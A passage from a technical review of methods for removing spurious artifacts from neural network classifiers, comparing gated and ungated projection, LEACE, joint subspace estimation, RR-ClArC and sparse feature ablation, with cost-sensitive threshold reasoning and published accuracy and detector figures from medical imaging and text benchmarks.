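The 40 points in the worked example lie between the middle two cases, so they are pessimistic but not absurd. The third case is milder than the fourth because projection also moves inputs with very low scores a long way, and a one-sided gate leaves all of those inputs unchanged. In the fourth case, the gate prevents only one point of the six-point loss. Something similar to the fourth case happened in the green-box ResNet18, where ungated projection seems to have made the model misclassify every clean class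 1 bird but no clean class 0 bird.

A prediction flips only if the shift is larger than the network's margin for that input, so the harm depends on the margin as well as the distance. A very pale benign lesion might have a large enough margin that even a large shift wouldn't change its prediction. No published experiment seems to have measured the harm to wrongly flagged inputs separately.

A badly fitted vector makes the shared error worse. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a probe can put weight on the main task's features even when the concept's own features separate the examples perfectly and the task features occupy separate coordinates. Their probe is trained to maximise its margin, the gap between its boundary and the nearest examples. If the task features also separate those nearest examples, using them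 widens the margin. The trained probe therefore gives them some weight, although it could reach 100% accuracy without them.

A made-up example shows how such a tilt affects a gate. Let the first coordinate represent the artifact and the second represent pale skin, both measured from a clean mean of (0, 0). The right direction is (1, 0), but the fitted one is v = (0.87, 0.5). A clean image of a very pale patient at (0, 4) scores 0.5 × 4 = 2, which may be enough for the gate to flag it. If so, the projection moves it to (−1.7, 3), which removes a quarter of its paleness and pushes its artifact coordinate below zero. If patches lower the network's malignancy score, the negative artifact coordinate raises it. A clean image of average paleness sits at (0, 0), so the gate doesn't flag it, but the projection wouldn't have moved it anyway.

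Kumar and colleagues call this mixing, because the corrected artifact coordinate now depends on a task feature. They studied repeated projection on text classifiers, not gating. In their experiments on four datasets, the projection removed more of the task features as the correlation between task and concept increased, and eventually reduced the classifier to chance accuracy. Artifacts are by definition correlated with the label in the training data, so such a correlation is normal for an artifact detector.

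A subspace can detect an artifact well without removing it cleanly. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) linked a subspace of a network's activations to an invalid strategy based on Chinese characters. The subspace ranked a random case of the strategy above a random other case 90.9% of the time. The paper proposes correcting the prediction by subtracting the same subspace's contribution, but subspaces of this kind still held some contributions unrelated to the strategy, so the correction can also remove those.

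Detection and removal don't have to use the same direction, and there are reasons to use different ones. Pahde and colleagues compared the weights of a linear classifier with a pattern-CAV, which for two groups of examples is the difference between their mean activations. In VGG16, classifier weights were better at separating images with and without a concept, while pattern-CAVs aligned better with the change that adding the concept caused. A classifier could, for instance, subtract some paleness from the score so that it doesn't mistake pale skin for a reflection, which is useful for detection but harmful if the same weights are used for projection.

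Bareeva and colleagues use different directions for the gate and the projection. The gate uses a support vector machine (SVM), a type of linear classifier, and the projection uses a pattern-CAV. For the green box in ResNet18, the pattern-CAV had a cosine similarity of 0.824 with the real change in activations, while SVM weights fitted to the same examples had a similarity of only 0.101. The gate's SVM still classified 94.1% of held-out examples correctly. This probably explains why the gate could spare nearly all the clean class 1 birds that lay far along the projection's direction.

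Across their experiments, the artifact gate left at most about 9% of the clean loss that ungated projection caused, compared with a third in the pessimistic example above. That is fairly strong evidence against the objection in these settings. But the remaining loss could be small because the detectors seldom erred or because they erred on inputs where it did no harm, and the published figures don't show which. If the detectors seldom erred, the result may not hold for an artifact that is harder to detect.

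Separate directions also can't help if pale skin and reflections produce the same activations at the layer that the gate and the projection both use. No probe on that layer could then tell them apart, though a detector that works on the image itself might.

The objection leaves out one advantage of using the same direction for the gate and the projection. The artifacts that such a gate misses have low scores, so the projection would have moved those inputs only a little. Their average G is probably lower than that of the artifacts it finds. If missed photographs in the worked example would have gained 10 points instead of 30, the loss from misses would fall from 0.15 to 0.05 points overall. A shared direction therefore tends to make each false positive more harmful and each miss less harmful.

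### Where to put the threshold

The balance between the two errors depends on how readily the gate flags an input. Suppose the detector gives a probability q that the input contains the artifact. Flagging it gains G with probability q and loses L with probability 1 − q, and not flagging it changes nothing. Flagging is worthwhile if qG > (1 − q)L, which means

q > L / (L + G)

With L = 6 and G = 30, the threshold is 6/36, or about 17%. The gate should then correct many inputs that are probably clean, because the gain from a repair is five times the average harm.

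This applies a general rule from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. Ling and Sheng's *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (2008) gives the threshold as the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative. Here those costs are L and G, respectively.

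Elkan advises measuring every outcome as a benefit or loss from one fixed baseline, because otherwise it is easy to count the same thing twice. For a gate, the natural baseline is the uncorrected network. A missed artifact then counts as zero, because the prediction is unchanged, and a detected one counts as a benefit of G. Subtracting G for each miss as well as adding G for each detection would double the apparent value of sensitivity.

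The simple rule assumes that L and G are the same for every input. Elkan points out that the loss from an error can differ between examples, as the loss from a fraudulent payment depends on its size. If clean inputs near the threshold would lose 40 points each, the threshold should be 40/70, or about 57%. An engineer who set it at 17% based on the average loss would flag far too many inputs. The rule should use the L and G of inputs near the threshold, which is one more reason to measure harm on flagged inputs separately.

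The detector's probability also has to reflect how common the artifact is where the gate will run. Researchers often train a detector on roughly equal numbers of examples with and without the artifact, which makes it overstate the chance of an artifact wherever artifacts are rare. Elkan gives a formula for correcting this, which assumes that only the prevalence has changed. Moving from a prevalence of 50% to one of 5% divides the odds by 19, so a detector output of 79% corresponds to a real probability of 17%. A cut-off at an output of 50% would flag every input with more than a 5% chance of containing the artifact.

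Bareeva and colleagues weighted their SVM examples to balance the two groups, so their gates probably behave as if inputs with artifacts were about as common as clean ones. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption explicitly in a gate for language models, which edits a neuron if the unwanted concept is more likely than not, assuming equal starting odds. Such gates flag too many inputs when the artifact's prevalence is below L/(L + G) and too few when it is above. If a detector ranks inputs well but gives unreliable probabilities, Ling and Sheng recommend trying different cut-offs on training data and keeping the best.

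Medicine has a standard way of judging such trade-offs. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, weight a test's false positives by the odds at the chosen threshold, then subtract them from its true positives to get the net benefit. With a threshold of L/(L + G), those odds are L/G, and the net benefit times G equals psG − (1 − p)fL. The paper compares each test with treating every patient and treating none. A gate must likewise have a higher net benefit than both ungated projection and no correction.

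Their method also helps when one kind of error is worse than the other. A man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not below, in effect regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Skin patches call for a similar judgment. Patches lower the malignancy score, so projection raises it for the inputs a gate flags. The errors that projection corrects will therefore mostly be missed cancers, and the errors it adds on clean inputs will mostly be false alarms. If catching one cancer is worth four false alarms, G rises from 30 to 120 and the threshold drops from 17% to about 5%. Using plain accuracy would set the threshold too high, because it counts both errors equally.

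### What clean accuracy hides

Correct flags can also reduce accuracy, although the analysis so far has treated G as positive. The artifact gate harmed EfficientNet-B0 on skin images with natural artifacts, giving a G of about −23 points. At a prevalence of 5%, this would lower overall accuracy by more than a point, and no test on clean images would show the loss. A more sensitive detector would increase it.

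If G is negative and L is positive, no threshold makes gating worthwhile. Elkan's rule applies only when a wrong decision is worse than a right one. Here, flagging an artifact does more harm than ignoring it, so the best policy is never to flag anything. In the opposite case, where projection helps both clean and artifact-bearing inputs, the best policy is to correct every input, which requires no detector.

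Whether G is negative depends partly on the test set. Let r be the share of artifact-bearing inputs on which the artifact points to the wrong class. Suppose projection repairs 60 of every 100 such predictions, and breaks 10 of every 100 on inputs where the artifact points to the right class. Then

G = 60r − 10(1 − r)

in percentage points. G reaches 30 when r is about 57%, and it is zero when r is one in seven. In an archive where every patch accompanies a benign lesion, r is zero and the correction can only appear to do harm. The drop in EfficientNet-B0 may be partly of this kind, because those images had their natural labels. Someone deciding whether to install a gate therefore needs an estimate of r for the clinic where it will run.

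Another hidden problem is that a network can learn from the absence of an artifact as well as its presence. In *What is Missing?* (2026), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 variant on skin images from ISIC after adding a coloured patch to every benign image and to no malignant one, so a missing patch was a perfect sign of malignancy. On test images without patches, the network recognised 99% of the malignant lesions but only 4% of the benign ones.

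A gate that detects patches would not act on any of these images. Clean accuracy had already fallen to 51% and would stay there, so the gate would appear to cause no loss. It also wouldn't help much on patched images, because successful projection makes them look clean to the rest of the network, which then classifies them as malignant.

Suppose a network computes a malignancy score by adding two numbers, and predicts malignancy when the total is positive. The lesion contributes −1 if it is benign and +1 if it is malignant. A patch contributes −2, and the absence of a patch contributes +2.

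| Input | Uncorrected | Perfect gate, patch reset to "absent" | Every input reset to halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, with patch | −3, right | +1, wrong | −1, right |
| Malignant, with patch | −1, wrong | +3, right | +1, right |
| Benign, clean | +1, wrong | +1, wrong | −1, right |
| Malignant, clean | +3, right | +3, right | +1, right |

The gate in the table makes no errors and loses no clean accuracy, yet the corrected network classifies every lesion as malignant. Resetting all inputs to a point halfway between patch and no patch solves the problem, but only because it changes the clean inputs too. The usual ungated projection wouldn't solve it either, since its reference point is the clean mean. The halfway reset works here because nothing else lies along the patch's direction. With real activations, it could do all the damage to clean inputs that gates are meant to prevent. Still,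 this argument against gating would hold even with a perfect detector.

Hesse and colleagues' attempts to retrain the network suggest the same conclusion, although they didn't test projection or gates. One version penalised the network for using patch pixels as evidence for the correct class. This raised accuracy on benign images without patches from 4% to 66%, but the network recognised only 17% of malignant images with patches added. Also penalising the use of patch pixels as evidence for the other class raised these figures to 74% and 43%. A network trained without any patches recognised 84% of the benign images, so suppressing the artifact's presence had left part of the shortcut in place.

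The more common an artifact is in its class, the stronger the evidence from its absence. In the images that Nauta and colleagues counted, 54% of benign lesions and all malignant ones lacked patches. A missing patch therefore multiplies the odds of malignancy by 1/0.54, or about 1.9, which is modest evidence. If an artifact appeared in only 5% of benign images and no malignant ones, the factor would be about 1.05, and the network would have little to learn from its absence.

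A weaker version of Hesse and colleagues' experiment fits this reasoning. With the bias in only half of the training samples, the network scored 82% on images without patches when uncorrected and 83% with either penalty. When the patches were swapped onto malignant images, accuracy still differed widely: 41% for the uncorrected network, 46% with the penalty on presence alone and 64% with the penalty on both presence and absence. The artifact's absence is thus mainly a danger to clean inputs when the artifact marks nearly all of one class. Reporting clean accuracy separately for each class would reveal the danger, as the 4% and 99% do, whereas comparing clean accuracy before and after gating would show no change.

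## The case for a more precise correction without a detector

A gate reduces how often a harmful edit runs. Several groups have instead tried to make the edit harmless enough to run on every input. If clean accuracy falls because the engineer removed the wrong direction, or too much of the right one, a better edit corrects that mistake directly. It also avoids the risk of a detector missing an artifact.

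### The direction that the artifact really takes

The direction of a probe's weights can differ from the artifact's true direction. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, and a patch raises the first by 1 while bright lighting raises both equally. A clean image then sits at (e, e) and a patched one at (1 + e, e), where e depends on the lighting. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, because this cancels the lighting and leaves 0 for a clean image and 1 for a patched one. Its weights point along (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the patch's true direction, (1, 0).

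Pahde and colleagues call such unrelated signals distractors. For a similar two-dimensional case, they proved that logistic regression and support vector machines favour weights tilted to cancel the distractor. The scale of the activations also matters. If one activation becomes 1,000 times larger, the component of the artifact's direction for that activation grows 1,000-fold, but the activation's weight in unpenalised logistic regression shrinks 1,000-fold.

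Their pattern-CAV reverses the regression. It predicts each activation from the artifact label t (1 if present, 0 if not) instead of predicting the label from the activations:

pattern-CAV = cov(h, t) / var(t) = (mean of h with the artifact) − (mean of h without it)

In the example, the lighting averages out if it has nothing to do with patches, and the difference is (1, 0).

Pahde and colleagues then compared the two kinds of vector in the retraining method RR-ClArC. They had added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019 and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays from one age group in a bone-age estimation dataset. Each cell gives percent accuracy on clean images, then on images with the artifact.

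| Network | Dataset | Uncorrected | SVM weights | Pattern-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ISIC2019 | 82 / 28 | 81 / 36 | 80 / 69 |
| VGG16 | Bone age | 78 / 50 | 69 / 70 | 78 / 75 |
| ResNet18 | ISIC2019 | 84 / 54 | 82 / 59 | 76 / 73 |
| ResNet18 | Bone age | 76 / 48 | 74 / 73 | 75 / 67 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ISIC2019 | 87 / 55 | 87 / 54 | 86 / 61 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Bone age | 79 / 46 | 79 / 50 | 74 / 61 |

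The pattern-CAV gave better accuracy on images with the artifact in five of the six cases, sometimes by a lot. Its effect on clean accuracy is less encouraging. For VGG16 on bone age, the SVM weights lowered clean accuracy by nine points and the pattern-CAV didn't lower it at all, which fits the argument well. But for ResNet18 on ISIC2019, the pattern-CAV lowered it by eight points and the SVM weights by two. A more accurate direction seems mostly to improve accuracy on images with the artifact, and only sometimes to reduce the accuracy loss on clean ones.

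The lighting example suggests why. Projection along the classifier's (1, −1) doesn't move clean images, because their two numbers are equal, but it moves a patched image only from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), so half of the patch's effect on the first number remains. Projection along (1, 0) removes the whole patch but also erases the lighting from the first number of every clean image.

### Measuring along one direction and subtracting along another

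In the example, a correction can remove the patch and leave clean images unchanged without a detector. It uses the classifier's weights to measure how much patch an image contains, then subtracts that amount along the patch's true direction. A patched image at (1 + e, e) measures 1 and moves to (e, e), while a clean image measures 0 and does not move.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived an edit that works much like this. When an artifact is simply present or absent, their formula reduces to

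h' = h − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where δ is the pattern-CAV, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and μ is their overall mean. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway, such as lighting. Replacing Σ with the identity matrix and μ with the clean mean gives P-ClArC again. The choice of μ means that LEACE does shift clean images a little, but in the example it shifts them all by the same amount.

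After LEACE edits a model's activations, no linear classifier can predict the artifact from them with a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function. Belrose and colleagues proved that this holds exactly when inputs with and without the artifact have the same mean activation. Of all the edits that achieve this by multiplying the activations by a fixed matrix and adding a constant, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change.

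The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, but the rest of a network may not be linear. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even a linear score can still help show which of two inputs has the artifact, because distributions with equal means can differ.

Neither property protects accuracy on the task. A small change can flip a prediction if it lies along a direction the network relies on, and squared distance doesn't measure that reliance. The guarantee can even force a loss of accuracy, because any linear score has the same average in two groups with the same mean activation. In the skin images that Nauta and colleagues counted, every patched lesion is benign, but about 20% of the unpatched ones are malignant. A linear malignancy score that was right about every image would have a higher average among the unpatched lesions, so LEACE rules it out.

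The same correlation contaminates δ. If patches and malignancy have additive effects on the activations, the difference in means across this archive equals the patch's effect plus about a fifth of the difference between benign and malignant lesions. Fitting LEACE on benign images alone would avoid this, but its guarantee would then hold only among benign images.

Even so, LEACE can erase a concept with little loss of accuracy. Belrose and colleagues tested it on Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies labelled with gender and profession. Erasing gender from the last layer of BERT, a language model, lowered the accuracy of profession predictions from 79.3% to 77.3%. A measure of the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier afterwards raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap grew back to 0.158. These figures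 don't measure accuracy on clean data, because everyone described has a gender, so no biography counts as clean.

A second experiment shows how much the form of the edit matters. The researchers erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, and to 3.24 with SAL, an older method that offers the same guarantee but ignores correlations between activations. Erasing random directions left the loss at 0.69. A language model needs grammar, so part of the rise is the intended effect of the erasure. The extra 1.5 bits per byte under SAL are probably unintended damage, which LEACE avoided without a detector.

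### Telling the edit about the task

LEACE's trouble comes from ignoring the task, so an obvious step is to use the task labels as well. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) fit two linear classifiers at once, one for the artifact and one for the task, and require their weights to be perpendicular. Without this constraint, if cows usually stand on grass, a classifier for grass might use the cow's horns, and erasing "grass" would erase the horns too.

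The method repeats this fit to build a set of directions for each concept. It assigns a direction to the artifact only if that direction predicts the artifact label better than always guessing the most common label, and better than it predicts the task label. It then projects out the artifact's directions and trains a new linear classifier on what remains.

The researchers used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, and matched the background to the bird's type in 90% of the training images. They tested on images whose backgrounds were unrelated to the bird's type. The table gives percent accuracy.

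| Method | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 98.4 | 77.5 | 72.9 | 92.0 | 86.7 |
| LEACE | 61.1 | 91.1 | 95.4 | 78.6 | 78.5 |
| Joint subspaces | 91.9 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 88.8 | 90.4 |

LEACE reversed the shortcut here, so birds on their usual background became harder to classify. This fits the argument about equal averages, because a classifier that must give land and water photographs the same average score has to compensate for the landbirds on land. When backgrounds and birds were unrelated in training as well, all three methods scored between 89.6% and 89.7%. The loss under LEACE therefore came from the correlation, and task labels were enough to prevent that loss.

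Another experiment bears more directly on clean inputs. Holstege and colleagues trained BERT to recognise contradictory sentence pairs, using only pairs without an added "!!" at the end. The network could not have learned a shortcut from the exclamation marks, so a harmless correction should not have changed its accuracy. Joint estimation left accuracy unchanged, but the other methods lowered it, with larger losses as the correlation in the data used to fit them increased.

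However, when BERT's training data included the exclamation marks, joint estimation only matched LEACE. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had made the two concepts overlap in the network. This is a serious limit because joint estimation, like P-ClArC, assumes perpendicular directions. But it needs only some informative directions to be perpendicular, and a large network may have many that are.

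### Retraining instead of editing

Another option is to leave the activations alone and teach the later layers not to use the artifact. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, introduced RR-ClArC for this purpose. It freezes the network up to the chosen layer and fine-tunes the rest with an added penalty:

penalty = (∇f(h) · v)²

The expression in brackets is the slope of the network's output f along the artifact's direction v. When the slope is zero, a small change in the amount of the artifact doesn't affect the output.

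Dreyer and colleagues tested three networks on four datasets, using the pattern-CAV, which they call the signal-CAV, for both projection and RR-ClArC. Across the twelve combinations, projection lowered clean accuracy by an average of 11.4 points, and RR-ClArC lowered it by 1.8. The table shows the four cases in which projection lowered clean accuracy by more than ten points. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then on images with the artifact. The ISIC2019 artifact was a message hidden in the lowest bits of the pixel values. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the artifact was shirt collars, which are rare among the blond people in the set.

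| Network | Dataset | Uncorrected | Projection | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | CelebA | 93.7 / 82.8 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| ResNet18 | ISIC2019 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Bone age | 78.2 / 44.3 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | ISIC2019 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 78.7 / 75.6 |

In the last row, projection removed a single artifact along a vector of the more accurate kind, and clean accuracy still fell by 64.5 points. This is strong evidence that badly fitted vectors are not the only cause of clean loss. RR-ClArC did far better with the same vector, but clean accuracy still fell by 5.5 points. It also fell by 4.6 points for EfficientNet-B0 on CelebA, where projection had caused no loss. Dreyer and colleagues expect some clean loss of this kind whenever the artifact's direction also carries useful information.

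RR-ClArC can also address the problem of the zebra's stripes without a detector, by applying its penalty to the output for only one class. The researchers added timestamps to ImageNet photographs of tench, a kind of fish, and then penalised the timestamp's influence on the "tench" output alone. This preserved accuracy on classes such as "digital clock", which need similar features, whereas projection lowered it.

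### Sparse features as a built-in gate

All of these methods start from a known artifact. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations themselves and learns to rebuild them from a large dictionary of directions, of which only a few are active on any one input:

h = f₁(h)v₁ + f₂(h)v₂ + … + b + ε(h)

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(h) is how strongly the feature is active, b is a constant, and ε(h) is the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. If feature j represents the artifact, setting it to zero gives

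h' = h − fⱼ(h)vⱼ

When the feature is inactive, fⱼ(h) is 0 and the activation doesn't change. The edit therefore needs no separate detector, since fⱼ(h) determines both whether the edit changes the activation and how much it subtracts. This works only if ablation sets the feature to zero, because setting it to its average would add a little of the artifact to every input on which the feature is inactive.

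A built-in gate makes the same two kinds of error as a separate one. The patch feature might also be active on round moles, so that ablating it alters clean images of them, or it might stay inactive on a faint patch and leave the shortcut in place. But ablating a feature that is only weakly active on a clean image causes only a small change, whereas an on-off gate applies the full projection whenever it is triggered.

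Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features in a method called SHIFT, described in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained autoencoders on the layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model, with 64 times as many features as each layer has activations. They then estimated how much a classifier's output would change if each feature were set to zero. A person looked at the influential features and removed those unrelated to the task.

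The SHIFT experiment used biographies of professors and nurses from the Bias in Bios dataset. Gender predicted profession perfectly in the training data, but the test data was balanced. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession that the classifier got wrong most often.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
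| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Removing individual neurons instead of features raised profession accuracy only to 75.5%, so using the finer units mattered. The result is impressive because the method received no examples in which gender and profession disagreed. Joint subspace estimation couldn't work on such data, since the two labels would be identical. But the table doesn't compare the same clean inputs before and after ablation, so we can't tell from it how often the features were active when they shouldn't have been.

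Missing features may be the bigger problem. The unexplained part ε(h) accounted for 1–15% of the variance in activations, and ablation leaves it unchanged. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the circuit analysis on Bias in Bios with a general autoencoder and a specialised, fine-tuned one. Its circuit diagrams use a separate symbol to mark error terms that influence the classifier but that no feature captures. An artifact that is rare in the autoencoder's training data could easily end up in this unexplained part.

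### When the artifact and the evidence coincide

Supporters of gating can reply that any fixed linear edit that erases the artifact, however well chosen, also erases clean evidence that lies in the same direction. Let a be the change in activations that the artifact causes, and let u be a difference between the activations of two clean inputs that helps to classify them. Multiplying all activations by a matrix P erases the artifact only if Pa = 0, and preserves the evidence only if Pu = u. These conditions cannot both hold if u is a multiple of a. If P then erases the artifact, two clean lesions that differ only by u become identical, and retraining the later layers cannot make them distinguishable again.

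An edit that erases a and preserves u can exist whenever they point in different directions, even if they partly overlap. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes one such method, SPLINCE, which gives the same guarantee as LEACE while preserving the covariance between the activations and the task label. But these edits become unstable as the angle θ between a and u shrinks, because any matrix that erases a and preserves u must stretch some other difference by a factor of at least 1/sin θ. At 10 degrees the factor is about 5.8, so small irrelevant variations could become large enough to change predictions.

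A gate avoids this limit because it applies different edits to different inputs. Suppose patches and pale skin both raise the same number, but pale skin never raises it above 3 and patches always raise it to at least 4. A gate with a cut-off of 3.5 removes the patches and leaves pale clean images alone. It still removes the paleness from patched images, and it depends on a difference between patched and clean images that the detector can measure.

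Bareeva and colleagues report the cosine similarity between the vector for each of the ten background objects in the bird scenes and the average direction of each class in EfficientNet-B0. It was above 0.5 or below −0.5 in 36 of the 100 pairs. One object had a similarity of 0.90 with a class whose images had never contained it. This overlap helps explain why the network lost so much clean accuracy under ungated projection.

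But a similarity of 0.90 is an angle of about 26 degrees, for which the stretch factor is only 2.3. So the overlap is bad for projection, which removes everything along the artifact's direction, but it doesn't show that every ungated edit must fail. The experiment also removed ten directions at once, which can remove more of the evidence. It is unknown whether an edit like LEACE or SPLINCE would have kept most of the accuracy in these networks.

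### Data needs and direct comparisons

Methods without a detector still require knowledge of the artifact, unless they use sparse features. They differ mainly in which labels they need and whether they require retraining the network.

| Correction | What it needs beforehand | What runs on each input |
|---|---|---|
| Projection with a pattern-CAV | Examples with and without the artifact | One subtraction |
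| LEACE | The same, with enough examples to estimate the covariance | One subtraction |
| Joint subspaces | Artifact and task labels, including examples that break the correlation | A projection and a new final classifier |
| RR-ClArC | Artifact examples, training data and access to the weights | Nothing extra |
| Sparse feature ablation | A trained autoencoder and a person to judge its features | The autoencoder |
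| Gated projection | Artifact examples for both the vector and the detector | The detector, and the later layers again if it flags the input |

For someone who already has examples of the artifact, adding a linear detector to projection takes little extra work. Joint estimation also needs malignant lesions with patches, which the skin archive lacks. RR-ClArC added about 20% to the time needed to fine-tune VGG16, a small increase for a hospital that owns its model, but a hospital that can't change the weights can't use the method.

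Direct comparisons with gates matter more than any of these arguments. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* reports that RR-ClArC outperformed gated projection for ResNet50 on skin images with the black circle. But RR-ClArC retrains the model, so this result doesn't show whether a better edit without retraining could match a gate.

A better edit can also be combined with a gate. Bareeva and colleagues list LEACE among the corrections that a gate could control, but leave the experiment to future work. The quantity δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) in the LEACE formula already measures how strongly an input seems to contain the artifact, so applying a cut-off to it would create a gate. This gate would have the same weakness as any detector that uses the same score as the edit.

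## How often artifact detectors err, and on which inputs

Researchers have measured how well detectors find a range of artifacts, mostly on images from the same source as the training data. They rarely measure the harm to wrongly flagged inputs directly, but comparing gated with ungated accuracy gives an estimate.

### How researchers find and score artifacts

A detector can only look for artifacts that someone has already noticed. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* describes ways of finding candidate artifacts. For each image in a class, the researchers computed a heatmap of the pixels that drove the prediction. They then grouped similar heatmaps and looked for groups that differed from the rest. A person has to inspect these groups, because an unusual one may reflect a valid but rarely used basis for prediction.

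In a ResNet50 trained on ISIC2019, this method found melanoma photographs with a black circle around the lesion. It missed rulers, which appear in different places and so produce dissimilar heatmaps. Grouping the images by which internal features mattered, instead of by which pixels mattered, also found the rulers. Grouping the network's neurons also revealed hair and a bluish tint.

Common artifacts can be hard to notice too. The heart recordings with added static noise formed a clear group, but the group didn't look unusual because it made up half of the class. A different method, which sorts a class's predictions into typical strategies, exposed the noise. If none of these methods finds an artifact, nobody builds a detector for it, so a gate misses every instance and published error rates don't include it.

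After a person confirms an artifact, the researchers fit a linear SVM to the known examples and use its weights to compute a bias score for every other image. An annotator checks the highest-scoring images that lack an artifact label, corrects any wrong labels, and fits the SVM again. When a gate uses this score, no annotator checks the images it flags.

### How well the scores separate images

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* reports two measures of these scores on unseen test images. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random image with the artifact scores higher than a random one without it. For average precision, the images are ranked from highest score to lowest. Precision at a given image is the share of images up to and including it that have the artifact, and average precision is the mean of these shares over all images with the artifact.

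Each cell below gives AUROC, then average precision. The black circle, timestamp and brightness are planted artifacts, and the others occur naturally.

| Artifact | VGG16, 4th convolutional layer | VGG16, last convolutional layer | ResNet50, last block | Vision transformer, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid (skin) | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| Ruler (skin) | 0.99 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
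| Black circle (skin) | 0.98 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.83 |
| Timestamp (digestive tract) | 0.97 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.43 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.99 / 0.90 |
| Pacemaker (chest X-ray) | 0.70 / 0.16 | 0.96 / 0.82 | 0.95 / 0.77 | 0.86 / 0.47 |
| Brightness (chest X-ray) | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Most of these detectors are very good. The main exception is the pacemaker detector, whose performance depends heavily on the choice of layer. In VGG16, its AUROC rises from 0.70 at the fourth convolutional layer to 0.98 at the tenth, then falls slightly to 0.96 at the last. In the vision transformer, an X-ray with a pacemaker scores lower, on average, than 14% of the X-rays without one. A gate using the transformer's detector would have to either miss many pacemakers or flag a large share of clean images.

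A single neuron can also serve as a detector. The best neuron in each layer, chosen on validation data, usually did worse than the SVM. For band-aids at VGG16's last convolutional layer, average precision was 0.32 with the neuron and 0.98 with the SVM. But for pacemakers in ResNet50's last block, the neuron scored 0.95 and the SVM 0.77, so both are probably worth trying.

### Why an AUROC of 0.98 can mean many false alarms

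The timestamp detector at VGG16's last convolutional layer has an AUROC of 0.98 but an average precision of only 0.43. Average precision can be this low despite the high AUROC because timestamps are rare. The researchers added them to 10% of the images in one class, so fewer than 10% of all images have one.

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 images have a timestamp, and a detector gives its 19 highest scores to clean images and its next 30 to the timestamped ones. Each timestamped image then scores higher than 98% of the 970 clean images, so AUROC is 0.98, but average precision is about 0.41. The highest cut-off that catches every timestamp also flags the 19 clean images, which are 39% of all flagged images.

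If 29 timestamps instead come first and the last one scores below every clean image, AUROC is almost the same, at 0.97, but average precision is also 0.97. This detector rarely raises a false alarm, but it can't catch the last timestamp without flagging every clean image too. The best single neuron in the same VGG16 layer, which had an AUROC of 0.97 and an average precision of 0.83, may behave similarly. AUROC alone therefore doesn't show which kind of error a gate will make.

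A detector with low precision can have little effect on clean accuracy. In the example with 19 false alarms, the false positive rate is 2%. Ungated projection lowered VGG16's clean accuracy on the digestive-tract images by 19 points. If projection harms the wrongly flagged images as much as it harms clean images on average, a 2% false positive rate would lower clean accuracy by about 0.4 points. False alarms matter more when the gate is compared with no correction at all, because a rare artifact leaves few repaired images to offset them.

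Some of the false alarms may not be errors, because natural artifacts resembling the planted ones appeared in high-scoring images that had no planted timestamp or black circle.

### Detectors trained separately

A gate can also use a separate network that takes the image as input instead of the classifier's activations. Chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), are a good test of this approach because classifiers for the condition often learn to rely on them.

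Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, trained drain detectors on X-rays from NIH-CXR14, an American dataset. Two of the researchers, neither with medical training, had labelled the drains. Against these labels, AUROC was about 0.60 for a ResNet50, 0.86 for an Inception network and 0.92 for a modified DenseNet. The modified DenseNet still scored 0.90 on held-out images labelled by a radiologist. On PadChest, a Spanish dataset, the same design scored between 0.78 and 0.84 for drains, depending on whose labels it was scored against.

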